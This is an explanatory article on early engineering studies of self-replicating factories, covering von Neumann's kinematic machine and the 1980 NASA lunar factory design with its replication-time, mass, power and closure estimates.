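# Early Engineering Studies of Self-Replicating Factories: Replication Times and Self-Made Parts

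## What is a self-replicating factory, and what does it mean for one to be "closed"?

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can make and assemble a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy, with or without people running it. Because the copies can also build factories, capacity grows in proportion to the capacity that already exists, so a small first investment could in principle become a very large industry. Space engineers took a particular interest because shipping a whole industry to the Moon would cost far more than shipping a small part of one and letting it build the rest out of lunar soil.

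Nobody has built such a factory. In 1980, a summer study sponsored by NASA designed one for the Moon, and Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Freitas and Merkle later surveyed the field in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). In their 2020 chapter *The Next Evolution*, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin still called a physical general-purpose replicator that gathers all its own materials "a distant dream".

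### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann did the first rigorous work on the problem. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he asked whether an assembly of simple parts, placed in a reservoir where many more such parts float, could build exact copies of itself. He concluded that it could. Later writers call this the kinematic machine because it works by moving parts around.

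Von Neumann thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, and a list reconstructed from his talks that year has only eight. Four of them handle signals. The other four are a rigid girder, an organ that welds two parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, Burks (1969), who edited the work von Neumann left unfinished, describes the parts drifting at random on the surface of an endless lake. When a part bumps into the machine, the machine tests it with a signal. A signalling part passes the signal on, a muscle contracts, and a girder does neither. If the instructions call for that part next, the machine joins it to the growing copy. Otherwise the part goes back into the lake.

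The instructions sit on a tape, which the machine also builds out of girders. The tape is a zigzag chain in which a girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Von Neumann then divided the machine into a unit that builds whatever the tape describes, a unit that copies tapes, and a controller. The controller first has the builder work from a tape describing all three units. It then has the copier duplicate that tape, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. This answers an old objection that a machine holding a full description of itself would need a description of the description, and so on for ever. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine uses it once as instructions to carry out and once as a pattern to copy.

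Von Neumann did not develop the machine much further. He left out energy, perhaps meaning to add a battery to the parts list later, and Freitas and Merkle note that nobody ever built the machine or fully designed it. Von Neumann turned to a more abstract model on a checkerboard of cells, which was better suited to mathematical proof.

Von Neumann's kinematic machine builds its copy from switches, girders, muscles and other finished parts that it finds in a lake, so it never has to make them. In a 1949 lecture, von Neumann warned that anyone who picks parts that are too large and capable has "defined the whole problem away". He said his own list of parts had "thrown half of the problom out the window", possibly the more important half, because it left out how nature makes such parts from molecules. A factory designer faces a similar problem. The Moon supplies only soil, so a factory there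 needs machines to dig it, separate the metals, cast and cut them, draw the wire and wind the motors, and it has to copy those machines too.

Replicators differ in how much they rely on their surroundings. The NASA team gave an extreme example, a robot that "reproduces" by inserting one missing fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. At the other extreme would be a machine that makes a copy out of nothing, which no machine or living thing does. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for all the outside facilities a replicator needs for its inputs and outputs, a term Taylor and Dorin discuss in *More Recent Developments*. A replicator that needs a more elaborate frame is less autonomous.

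### One replication time, several growth rates

A self-replicating factory grows from a *seed*, an initial package of machines; the NASA team chose a seed of 100 tons. The *replication time* is how long a factory takes to make its own mass of working machinery. The *doubling time* is how long total capacity takes to double. The *bootstrapping time* is the time from placing the seed to reaching a target, either a given capacity or full self-sufficiency.

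A small example shows how much these can differ. The NASA team worked with a 100-ton seed that spends its first year setting itself up and then makes 100 tons of its own machinery a year, so its replication time is one year. A target output of 800 tons a year requires eight units. The time needed to reach it depends on what the units do with their time, and the table gives three cases. The first follows the NASA team's simple growth formula, and the other two are plain arithmetic on the same seed. All times are in working years, the team's unit of operating time. In the team's growth table, one working year takes up two calendar years.

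| How the units build | Replication time | Doubling time | Bootstrapping time to eight units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit builds one copy alone, and the copy starts work at once | 1 | 1 | 4 (8 calendar years) |
| All finished units build the next copy together | 1 | about 0.7 | 3.6 (about 7 calendar years) |
| Each unit builds one copy alone, but the copy needs a year of set-up, as the seed did | 1 | about 1.4 | 6 (12 calendar years) |

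In the second case, the first copy takes a year, the next half a year, and the next a third of a year, because each finished unit helps build the later ones. In the third case, the number of working units in successive years is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The doubling time therefore equals the replication time only if each unit builds one copy alone and the copy starts work as soon as it is complete. A replication time of one year does not by itself determine how fast the industry grows, much less when it reaches a useful size.

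### Closure

Closure is the degree to which a factory can supply everything needed to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest imagining the whole factory taken apart, down to the last screw, and asking whether the factory could have made each piece. If there is any piece it could not have made, the factory lacks closure of parts and cannot fully replicate.

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds of closure. Matter closure means that the system can handle and shape materials in every way its own construction requires. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to drive that construction. Information closure means that it can command and control every process involved. A lunar factory steered by remote control from Earth could have full matter and energy closure but only partial information closure. It would still be a self-replicating factory, because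 the definition used here allows human control.

Taylor and Dorin draw a further distinction within matter closure. A machine has *production closure* if it can construct all of its components, and *material closure* if it can collect all the raw materials from where it operates. A machine shop might have production closure without material closure, because it could cut every part of its own lathes but still depend on a steelworks for the steel bar.

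The NASA team set three tests for each kind of closure. The factory must be able to make every item, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. The team called these qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure. Suppose a factory contains a thousand ball bearings and one machine for making them. It passes the first test if the machine can make the right sort of bearing, the second if it can make all thousand, and the third if it can do so within the planned replication time. The team applied the tests to eleven functions of the factory, from mining and materials extraction through parts-making and assembly to storage, repair, computing and power.

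They suggest adding machines if the factory cannot make something, or cannot make enough of it. If it cannot make the thing fast enough, they suggest changing the machine or allowing more time. A factory can therefore come closer to closure if it is given longer to replicate. Saying that a factory can make nearly all of itself in ten years is a much weaker claim than saying it can do so in one, and a short replication time means little until one knows how much of the factory it covers.

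A closure percentage also depends on whether it is measured by mass, part count or chemical element, and these measures are not interchangeable. If a 100-ton factory with 100,000 parts imports 5 tons of chips, sensors and bearings, totaling 40,000 parts, it is 95% closed by mass but only 60% closed by part count. Closure by chemical element depends on whether the local soil holds enough of each element, and the NASA study's closure percentages are of this kind.

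### Vitamins, and why a closed factory still needs supplies

The parts or materials that a partly closed factory must import are called *vitamins*. Freitas and Merkle explain the term by comparison with humans, who can reproduce but must take in vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make themselves. The usual vitamins are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. Several studies around 1980 estimated that space manufacturing could reach 90 to 96% closure, with the remaining 4 to 10% sent from Earth, but they considered factories that make particular products, not factories that make themselves.

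Whether a part should be a vitamin, meaning imported rather than made by the factory, depends less on the part's weight than on the weight of the plant that makes it. Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, points out that 96% closure would cut the mass sent to the Moon for a self-replicating lunar system by a factor of 25. Of the remaining 4%, microchips are the least suitable to make on site, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of machine to product at roughly 35,000 to one. A factory that made its own chips would have to start with a chip plant and copy it in every generation to save a few ounces of freight. This isn't worthwhile early in a factory's growth. Once the factory is large, the chip plant is a small share of the total and serves many more machines, so it can make sense to import fewer kinds of parts as the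 factory grows.

A closed factory needs no deliveries from outside suppliers. Even with no vitamins, it takes in sunlight and soil from its own surroundings, and it manages these flows itself. A truly isolated system could not replicate without breaking the laws of thermodynamics, an objection the NASA team addressed directly.

### Does the list of parts ever end?

Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for other parts the factory cannot make. If the factory cannot make bearings, for example, the designer can add a bearing grinder, but the grinder has a spindle, a motor and an abrasive wheel that the factory may not be able to make either. It is not obvious whether this process ever ends. Arbib, a computer scientist who reviewed the theory in the late 1960s, called this the "fixed point problem of components".

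Freitas and Gilbreath state the condition in terms of an average. Let *n* be the mean number of new kinds of part that one must add in order to produce each kind already on the list. If *n* is one or more, the list grows without end and full closure is impossible. If *n* is below one, each round of additions is smaller than the last and the list settles. A list that starts with P kinds of part ends at

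P + nP + n²P + … = P / (1 − n).

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds, it ends with 2,000 when *n* is 0.5, 10,000 when *n* is 0.9, and 100,000 when *n* is 0.99. A factory that passes the test narrowly can therefore still need a very long list. The formula treats *n* as fixed, which is probably too pessimistic for a real factory. As the list gets longer, a new machine is more likely to use screws, shafts and motors that are already on it, so *n* falls. A designer can lower *n* further by standardising parts.

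Another argument in the NASA report, credited to von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, reaches the same conclusion by counting. If every existing machine were taken apart, there would be a finite number of kinds of part. Making them takes a finite number of operations, fewer than the kinds of part, since some machines can make several kinds. Those operations need a finite number of machines. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it starts from all existing machines, and a finite set can still be enormous. Von Neumann had argued that below some minimum number of parts, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. He guessed, without much confidence, that for his own elementary parts the minimum was in the millions.

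### The country that builds its own factories

The best evidence that the list does end is that industry already exists. Friedman argues that all the factories of the United States, taken together, can plainly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" No single plant comes close to doing this. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal, limestone and rubber and turned out finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in making and assembling parts. But that closure was for making cars, and making another River Rouge would require a different and longer list. Strictly, only the industry of the whole world proves the point, since the United States also imports materials and machinery.

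Freitas and Merkle argue that an economy can be self-replicating even though people do the work. By their definition, an economy that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating, whoever or whatever controls it. They also quote Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. To the complaint that such an economy would die out unless its people had children, they reply that the same workforce could carry on indefinitely if medicine abolished ageing.

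The second answer is right about what "closed" means, and it shows that full closure of matter and energy is possible, but not that machines could achieve it without people. Besides control, workers in a national economy supply manual work, eyesight and the ability to fix unforeseen problems. A factory without workers would need machines for all of this, and would have to make the parts for those machines too. For information closure, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as a different proof, since they copy themselves without anyone's help. This is weak support for an unmanned factory, because a virus relies on a computer that is already built and running, much as von Neumann's machine relies on parts already in the lake.

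Freitas and Gilbreath conceded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. The example of a country shows only that the minimum is no larger than a national economy, which is far larger than 100 tons.

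## What factory did the 1980 NASA study design, and where did its one-year replication time come from?

The 100-ton seed comes from a summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held at the University of Santa Clara, California, from 23 June to 29 August 1980. The study covered automation in space. Four of its members formed a team on self-replicating factories at the urging of NASA's Administrator, Robert Frosch. In ten weeks they designed two factories for the Moon and estimated the mass and power of each machine group in one of them.

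The team wanted NASA to have a lunar factory running early in the twenty-first century. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the team proposed starting with a laboratory demonstration in which one robot would assemble a second from ready-made subassemblies, and the second would assemble a third. The team expected the demonstration to take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. NASA did not fund the proposals.

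The team assumed a one-year replication time and a 100-ton seed, then estimated how heavy each group of machines would have to be to keep up that pace. The total was roughly 100 tons.

### Two designs

Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer, designed a factory that builds copies of itself. A refinery digs soil and turns it into bars, sheets and castings, which a parts plant makes into parts. Some of the parts go to a production shop, which makes goods for export. The rest go to a "universal constructor", a set of construction machines that builds a whole new factory nearby. The constructor has a fixed base with the master computer, and mobile units that carry the parts to the new site. When the copy is complete, the constructor loads it with instructions and hands over control.

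In this scheme, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods. If each factory builds all three at once, the first produces 3 copies, those produce 9, and those produce 27, for a total of 40 factories. Building three copies at once presumably takes three times as long as building one, so this takes nine replication times. If each factory instead builds its copies one after another, there are 326 factories after the same nine replication times, about eight times as many, because the early copies start building while the later ones are still unfinished.

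The team gave no mass or replication time for von Tiesenhausen's factory, but put its power demand in the gigawatt range and assumed a solar station covering tens of square kilometres.

Freitas designed the other factory, the *Lunar Manufacturing Facility* (LMF), and had a 56-page baseline ready by 8 July, two weeks into the study. The LMF is a single disk that grows outward from a 100-ton seed, although it could also build new seeds and send them elsewhere. The study's one-year replication time is for this design. The team noticed that the two designs were converging, since both needed materials processing, parts-making and assembly. They still differed greatly in size. The LMF seed needs about 1.7 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of the power von Tiesenhausen's factory would use.

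Both factories work without people. The team chose full autonomy because it was technically harder and because another part of the study had already covered remote control. The team added that workers on Earth could control the LMF remotely, or people could live in it and help it reproduce.

### From lunar soil to finished machine

The seed would land at a site that NASA had mapped in detail from orbit. Mobile robots would unpack it, put up a temporary solar array and set out three radio beacons so the machines could find their position. Mining robots would level the ground. Five paving robots would then use focused sunlight to melt the soil, which would cool into basalt slabs, forming a platform 120 metres across.

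Five robots pave the platform in one working year, while the other unpacking goes on alongside. The platform covers about 11,300 square metres, so each robot has to lay about a quarter of a square metre an hour. To double in size, the factory needs another 11,300 square metres or so, which would take the same five robots a second working year. That is as long as replication is supposed to take, which leaves no time to spare until the factory has built more paving robots.

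Once part of the platform is ready, the robots move the main computer to its centre. They then set up the solar canopy, the chemical plant, and the parts and assembly shops, in that order. The finished seed has two identical halves, each with its own chemical, parts and assembly sectors. Freitas made it round because a circle has the shortest edge for its area and keeps the distances inside short.

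Mining robots, modified front loaders, strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the platform and carry it to hoppers at the edge. On the way back, they dump waste from the chemical plant along the inner side of the pit. Paving robots can later cover this fill, so the pit moves outward as the factory grows.

The chemical sector first sorts the soil into minerals by electrophoresis, in which grains suspended in a liquid drift at different speeds under an electric field. It then dissolves the minerals in hydrofluoric acid, which breaks down the silicates that make up most lunar rock, and recovers metals, gases and heat-resistant oxides. It also makes the chemicals the rest of the factory uses.

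The parts sector turns these materials into components. About 300 distinct fabrication techniques were in wide use at the time, by the team's rough count, and in an appendix on the subject, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, it concluded that four would probably be enough for a factory to copy itself:

- Plaster casting makes most of the parts. A casting robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves the shape if it has no pattern, and the mould then receives molten aluminium or magnesium.
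- Vapour deposition makes thin sheet. Aluminium vapour condenses on a smooth plaster surface, and the sheet becomes mirrors, solar cells or, once a laser has sliced it, wire.
- Extrusion draws molten basalt into thread, which insulates the wire.
- Laser machining cuts, welds and polishes the parts that need a closer finish.

Basalt parts need iron moulds because plaster melts at nearly the same temperature as basalt, and iron is cast in moulds of heat-resistant cement. The water in wet plaster would boil away in the lunar vacuum before the plaster set, so the casting robot works in a chamber of low-pressure nitrogen.

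The team described the laser as an illustration and reported that manufacturing experts were split between lasers and electron beams. It also doubted the common objection that the tools in ordinary lathes and drills would weld to the workpiece in a vacuum. Steel does not vacuum-weld to aluminium, and ceramic tools do not weld to anything.

Finished parts go to a warehouse, which serves as a buffer against interruptions. Assembly robots fit the parts into subassemblies, inspection robots check them, and mobile robots carry them to the edge of the disk and build them into new machines. The mobile robots also make repairs.

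The main computer sits in a cellar at the hub, where the soil protects it from radiation, and directs smaller computers in each sector. The team estimated that a description of the whole factory and its site would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. About a third of that describes parts, because the team allowed 100,000 bits for each of a million parts, as if no two were alike. The map of the site takes up another large share.

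The solar canopy is a roof of solar cells held three or four metres above the ground by wires and lightweight columns. It covers the whole platform and grows with it.

### What the seed weighs

The team estimated the mass and power of each subsystem for a seed that makes 100 tons of its own components per working year. The figures are from Freitas and Gilbreath, with power converted to kilowatts.

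| Subsystem | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1,000 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12,000 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4,400 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts-making | 137–20,400 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 83–1,150 | 0.1–20 |
| Warehouse | 1,000 | 10 |
| Transport vehicles | 1,000 | 6 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4,000 | 40 |
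| Central computer | 2,200 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 | supplies power |
| **Total** | **63,100–145,600** | **470–11,500** |
| **Nominal seed** | **100,000** | **1,700** |

The totals leave out the plant for making electronics, which the team listed separately at 3,000 kg.

Almost all of the spread comes from the chemical and parts-making sectors. For parts-making, the team used older studies of space industry to find how many kilograms of plant were needed to produce one kilogram a second. It multiplied these ratios by the rate the LMF requires, which is 100 tons a year, or about 3.2 grams a second. The highest ratio, 6.4 million, came from Miller and Smith's 1979 MIT study of space manufacturing and gives a plant of 20,400 kg. The lowest, 43,000, was an estimate for heavy industry with human workers in Johnson and Holbrow's 1977 study of space settlements, and it gives 137 kg.

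A plant with Miller and Smith's ratio makes its own weight in parts in 74 days, and one with Johnson and Holbrow's ratio does so in 12 hours. That is an uncertainty of about 150-fold in the sector that makes the parts for every other sector. The low estimate of the sector's mass is also impossible for the design that the team described. According to the same appendix, the casting robot alone needs a stock of 2,600 kg of plaster, 19 times that estimate.

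The team thought the upper ranges were probably more appropriate. If the parts-making equipment weighs 20,400 kg and everything else stays at its lowest value, the minimum total mass rises from 63 to about 83 tons.

If a factory makes 100 tons a year, these totals imply that an 83-ton factory would make its own mass in 0.83 working years and a 146-ton factory in 1.46. One year therefore falls within the implied range of roughly ten to eighteen months of running time, provided that every subsystem works as specified. A larger seed would not replicate faster, because the team's estimates assume that a larger factory needs proportionally larger machines.

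The upper power estimate is also hard to meet with solar cells. Sunlight at the Moon carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so about 15 megawatts fall on a disk 120 metres across when the Sun is overhead. Supplying the nominal 1.7 megawatts would take cells with an efficiency of about 11%, which is reasonable, as von Tiesenhausen's design assumed 15%. The upper estimate of 11.5 megawatts would need 75%, which no solar cell has reached.

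At 15% efficiency, a canopy supplying 11.5 megawatts would have to be about five times the size of the platform and would weigh about 110 tons instead of 22. The chemical plant might not need such a large canopy if it took much of its energy as direct heat from mirrors. Otherwise, the upper estimate is well over 146 tons, and replication takes correspondingly longer.

### Why 100 tons, and why one year?

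The team called the one-year replication time a "strawman", engineers' slang for a provisional figure put forward for others to criticise. It called the 100 tons a trial value and gave several reasons for that figure.

The mass had to be something NASA could launch, and 100 tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. The team also called this value intermediate between earlier estimates, though it was near the top of the lower range. Freitas had argued for a 433-ton seed on an interstellar probe, a much harder mission, while O'Neill, Driggers and O'Leary had estimated 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves.

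Others had also already used the 100-ton figure, including Frosch, who mentioned a seed of that mass in a 1979 lecture in San Francisco, a year before the study he urged the team to do. Finally, the team thought a definite mass would help readers picture an unfamiliar idea better than a list of percentages would.

Only one of the reasons comes from the design itself. Machinery can shrink only so far and still work in proportion, and several LMF subsystems were already close to that limit in a 100-ton seed. Criswell, who worked on refining lunar soil, told the team that the smallest practical acid plant would weigh about 1,000 kg. The LMF has two, each 1,250 kg, so the seed could shrink by only a fifth before both reached that minimum. This is a reason not to make the seed much smaller, but it does not single out 100 tons.

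The team gave no separate argument for the replication time. It wrote one sentence, stating that a year seemed appropriate for reasons similar to those it gave for the mass. But most of those reasons have no bearing on time. A rocket's payload does not determine how fast a factory works after landing, and neither does the minimum size of an acid plant, unless one already knows how much soil the plant processes per hour.

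The team then used the assumed one-year replication time to size the machines. The table describes a seed that makes "100 ton/yr", and the study estimated the mass of the parts-making sector by multiplying that rate by a ratio. If the team had assumed six months, the same calculation would have given a sector twice as heavy. Because the one-year figure was an input, the LMF design is not evidence that a factory can copy itself in a year.

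The exercise still tested the plan, because the total mass could have come out at 1,000 tons, and the team would then have had to give up the one-year replication time or the planned seed mass. The total was between 63 and 146 tons, and the team concluded that it had "at least tentatively demonstrated" feasibility. The team also called the figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The test's value depends on whether the machines could work as fast as the plan requires, which the team checked for several steps in making parts.

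### Could the machines keep up?

The speed the casting robot needs depends on how many parts the factory has. The team had no parts list, and it estimated that compiling one and showing that the factory could make every item on it would take tens of thousands of hours of work, even for a simple system. It used a "typical part" instead.

The team assumed an average part mass of 0.1 kg, so a 100-ton factory has a million parts. This was a cautious choice, because lighter parts mean more of them and leave less time for each. An aircraft of about 100 tons has about 100,000 parts, averaging 1 kg, and a car has 3,000 to 4,500 parts, averaging about 0.5 kg. The British Interplanetary Society had assumed an average of 9 kg for a space probe.

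The rest follows from geometry:

1. An aluminium part of 0.1 kg, at a density of 3,000 kg per cubic metre, is about 3.2 centimetres across and covers about 0.001 square metres.
2. The casting bay is one square metre, and the team assumed that moulds fill only a tenth of it, so each casting cycle makes 100 parts.
3. A million parts therefore take 10,000 cycles a year, or one every 52 minutes.
4. Over 52 minutes, 100 parts allow the robot about 30 seconds for each mould.

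The team judged 30 seconds feasible because most parts would be simple or would have a pattern ready. It did not cite a machine that worked at this speed. Having patterns ready depends on another assumption, that the factory has only about 1,000 kinds of part, with about 1,000 copies of each. A library with one sample of each kind would then weigh just 100 kg.

The 30 seconds is a year divided by a million parts, so the time per part depends on the number of parts and robots, not the size of the bay. With parts of 0.5 kg, as in a car, there would be 200,000 of them and the robot would have about two and a half minutes for each. If carving a mould took five minutes, ten robots could still make a million parts a year. The seed would therefore need to carry a manageable number of casting robots under any of these assumptions. The calculation doesn't show whether one robot could carve, press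 and handle moulds of a thousand shapes without help, but the team thought the technology could be ready in a decade or less.

The check on vapour deposition is firmer because the team could compare it with a measured rate. The seed needs about 10,000 square metres of solar cells, each backed by aluminium sheet 0.3 millimetres thick. If the machine makes one square metre at a time, it has 52 minutes for each sheet and must deposit aluminium at 5.7 micrometres a minute. Commercial plants at the time reached about 50 micrometres a minute, nearly nine times as fast. Vaporising the metal takes about 2.9 kilowatts on average, which a mirror two metres across could supply.

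The same machine could instead produce wire at about a metre a second if the laser that slices the sheet and the machine that wraps the wire could keep up. The team did not determine whether they could.

For laser machining, the team assumed that one part in ten would need further work, with the laser travelling one metre over each. This comes to 100 kilometres a year, or 11.5 metres an hour. A 5.5-kilowatt laser of the period had welded steel a quarter of an inch thick at about 76 metres an hour, so one laser has several times the capacity needed for joining. Cutting is harder on the Moon than on Earth, where a jet of oxygen burns the metal as the laser cuts and supplies up to 80% of the energy. Cutting in a vacuum would take about five times the laser power, so the team suggested keeping some oxygen around the work.

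The team made a similar comparison for an ordinary computer-controlled machine tool from the firm Giddings and Lewis, which could carry out 174 operations on a block of metal in 43 minutes. At that rate, one machine would need 0.94 years to finish the LMF's 100,000 parts, with about 20 operations for each. That is just within the one-year limit, and the factory could carry several such machines.

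The check on basalt fibre is weaker. The team took a published design for a 111-ton plant that would make 9,100 tons of fibreglass a year on the Moon, and scaled its mass down in proportion to the 10 tons the LMF might need, which gave 122 kg. This assumes that a plant 900 times smaller works just as efficiently, although the team had chosen its seed mass partly because equipment stops scaling that way.

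Together, the checks are fair evidence that about 20 tons of equipment could cast, coat and cut a million simple aluminium parts in a year. They don't cover assembling those parts into a factory.

### Assembly, faulty parts and breakdowns

The same arithmetic applies to assembly. To fit a million parts in a year, the factory must add one every 31 seconds, around the clock. In the main text of their chapter, Freitas and Gilbreath describe the assembly sector and refer to an appendix for the details, but they don't calculate a time per joint.

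By a rough calculation, the number of joints does not seem to be the obstacle. If a robot arm needs five minutes to pick up, fit, fasten and check a part, about ten arms working without pause could handle a million parts in a year. At the upper estimate of 1,150 kg for assembly robots, each arm could weigh 115 kg.

The arms may not have been able to do the work at all. The team acknowledged elsewhere in the report that assembly was hard for the robots of 1980, that people still built robot arms by hand, and that the arms were weak for their weight. Its proposed demonstration would have taken five years to get a robot to assemble another robot from a few large, ready-made modules. The LMF's robots would have had to build furnaces, lasers, computers and acid plants, as well as other robots, from loose parts.

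The casting, coating and laser calculations include no allowance for faulty parts, which would add to the work. The team described an automated system at Lockheed that designed and machined parts to order, and reported that on average it got five out of six right. If the casting robot did no better, it would have to make 1.2 million parts to get a million good ones, and the time available for each would fall from about 31 seconds to 26. An inspection robot would also have to catch the bad parts, since a faulty bearing wastes far more time if it is built into a machine than if it is scrapped first.

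The calculations also leave no time for breakdowns, since they assume that every machine runs all year. The laser calculation uses a year of 8,722 hours, which is a calendar year rounded to 31.4 million seconds, and the casting and deposition calculations use nearly the same figure. If the casting robot were out of order for a fifth of the year, the remaining time would allow about 25 seconds a part. A spare robot could make up for this, but the factory would need spares for many kinds of machine, and their mass would add to the mass it has to copy.

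Wear is probably a smaller problem for whole machines than one might expect, because in a factory that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old and few have had time to wear out. But furnace linings, cutting tools, moulds and the steel balls that grind heat-resistant powder wear out quickly, and making replacements takes up output that would otherwise go into new machinery. The balls also shed iron into the powder, and the team planned to remove this iron with magnets.

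### Why a working year takes two calendar years

The text around the team's growth table gives no reason for counting each working year as two calendar years.

The most likely explanation is the lunar night. At most places on the Moon, the Sun is up for about two weeks and down for the next two. The LMF gets all its electricity from the solar canopy, and the paving robots and furnaces also run on focused sunlight, so a factory without stored energy would stand idle for half of every month.

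The parts-making calculations are based on 8,722 running hours, which a factory working only in daylight would take about two calendar years to accumulate. In the fibreglass plant that the team scaled down, workers would have to restart the thread-drawing at the beginning of each lunar day. For von Tiesenhausen's factory, the team suggested ways of working through the night, such as burning aluminium or magnesium in oxygen produced by day. That would shorten the calendar time but require a larger solar array to make the fuel.

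Stopping every two weeks would more than double the replication time, because the factory would also lose daylight to restarting. Metal would solidify in the furnaces, and the machines would have to survive a night far colder than any on Earth and start again without help. If each restart took two days, the factory would lose about a seventh of its daylight, and a year's work would take about two years and four months.

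The team did not always distinguish working years from calendar years. It allowed one working year to unpack the seed, which is two calendar years in its growth table, but it also described the finished factory as it would look one year after landing. According to the growth table, the first 100 tons of new machinery would be ready about four calendar years after landing, two for setup and two for replication.

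## What share of itself could the 1980 factory make?

The team never calculated what share of itself the LMF could make. The closure figure of 90 to 96% in its report comes from earlier studies of factories that do not copy themselves. The team's own calculation covers only chemical elements and gives the amount of soil the factory would have to process to obtain every element it needs. For parts, the team argued that closure was plausible but gave no percentage.

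### Where the 90 to 96% comes from

The figure appears in *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), the NASA study report's chapter on self-replicating factories. The team wrote that the figure held for "specific nonreplicating production applications". They credited it to three sources: a General Dynamics contractor report by Edward Bock, Miller and Smith's MIT study, and an article by O'Neill, Driggers and O'Leary. All three date from 1979 or 1980 and deal with manufacturing in space. Freitas and Zachary (1981) list them in full in a conference paper on the LMF.

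A plant that makes only solar cells could draw 96% of their mass from lunar soil even if all its furnaces and robots came from Earth. A self-replicating factory has to make its furnaces and robots too, so a high figure for solar cells is weak evidence of how much of itself such a factory could make. Friedman's factor of 25 has a similar limit, because he made it conditional on a lunar solar-cell project reaching 96%.

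The study's members used the idea of closure loosely themselves. Another team, which designed a factory in Earth orbit, anticipated "near-closure" in the opening pages of its chapter, NASA's *Nonterrestrial Utilization of Materials* (1982), and referred readers to the chapter on replicating factories. That chapter explains closure at length, but its figure of 90 to 96% comes from the earlier studies.

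The chapter also describes the Tukey ratio, a measure of dependence on outside supplies whose name comes from the draft notes of a 1980 workshop. In the team's version, it is the mass of outside supplies in a given period divided by the total mass of inputs that replication requires, so a factory that imports nothing has a ratio of zero. The result depends heavily on what counts as an input. If a factory imports 5 tons for each 100-ton copy and digs 4,500 tons of soil, imports are 5% of the finished machinery but only 0.1% of everything that enters the factory. The team did not specify whether to count the soil, and it did not calculate a Tukey ratio for the LMF.

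### How much soil each element requires

The team measured materials closure with the *extraction ratio*, the mass of raw soil that a factory must process per unit mass of finished machinery. For a single element, the ratio is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the finished factory by mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. The team used averages for the lunar maria, the dark plains, and set E at 0.93 for every element.

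Nitrogen makes a good example because it is scarce on the Moon. The factory needs it to make ammonia, which helps recover silica, and nitric acid, which it uses in making chips. Suppose that a 100-ton copy needs 400 kg:

1. The nitrogen is 400 kg out of 100,000 kg, so O is 0.004.
2. The soil contains 95.4 parts per million, so I is 0.0000954.
3. The plant recovers 93%, so E × I is about 0.0000887.
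4. R is 0.004 / 0.0000887, or about 45.

To obtain the 400 kg of nitrogen needed for a 100-ton copy, the factory must therefore process 4,500 tons of soil, or 45 kg for every kilogram of itself. Aluminium is far easier to obtain because it makes up 6.8% of the soil. Even a factory made entirely of aluminium would have an extraction ratio of only 16.

The ratio for a whole factory depends on whether the plant extracts every element from the same batch of soil or uses a separate batch for each. If it uses the same batch, the element scarcest relative to need sets the ratio. If it uses separate batches, the ratios for the individual elements add up. The team assumed that the LMF would extract all 18 elements from the same batch. Separate batches could make the ratio up to 18 times as high.

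The team then asked how closed a factory would be if it processed less soil than it needed. For each element, the factory gets the smaller of what it needs and what the soil yields. Adding these amounts for all the elements and dividing by the factory's mass gives the total closure. At an extraction ratio of 14, for instance, the factory in the example would get 14/45 of its nitrogen, or about 124 kg, and be 276 kg short. This shortfall lowers total closure by less than 0.3 percentage points.

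### What full closure costs

The result depends on what the factory is made of. The team had no parts list, so it tried three mixes of elements. The first, which Freitas had already used for his interstellar probe, came from US consumption of materials between 1972 and 1976. The second was "demandite", an imaginary material with the average composition of the non-renewable, non-fuel materials people use, based on US data for 1968. The third was the team's own list for the LMF. The soil figures below assume a 100-ton copy, and the last column shows how long a chemical plant sized for the team's LMF list would take to process that soil.

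| Mix of elements | Number of elements | Extraction ratio for full closure | Soil per copy (tons) | Time at 4,500 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LMF's own list | 18 | 45 | 4,500 | 1 year |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 | 36 years |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 | 66 years |

At a density of about 1.6 tons per cubic metre, 4,500 tons of soil would cover an area the size of the LMF's platform 25 centimetres deep. The 298,400 tons for the US mix would cover it more than 16 metres deep, several times the usual thickness of the loose soil on the maria.

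For the US mix, processing that soil within a year would take a chemical plant of roughly 1,300 to 5,700 tons, since the designs the team compared needed 140 to 600 tons of plant for each kilogram of soil per second. A 100-ton factory could not contain such a plant, let alone copy it every year.

In all three cases, closure passes 90% at an extraction ratio between 2 and 14, or 200 to 1,400 tons of soil. This modest amount of soil supplies most of the factory's weight because seven elements (oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminium, magnesium and titanium) make up 98% of the soil by mass, and machines contain a lot of the same elements.

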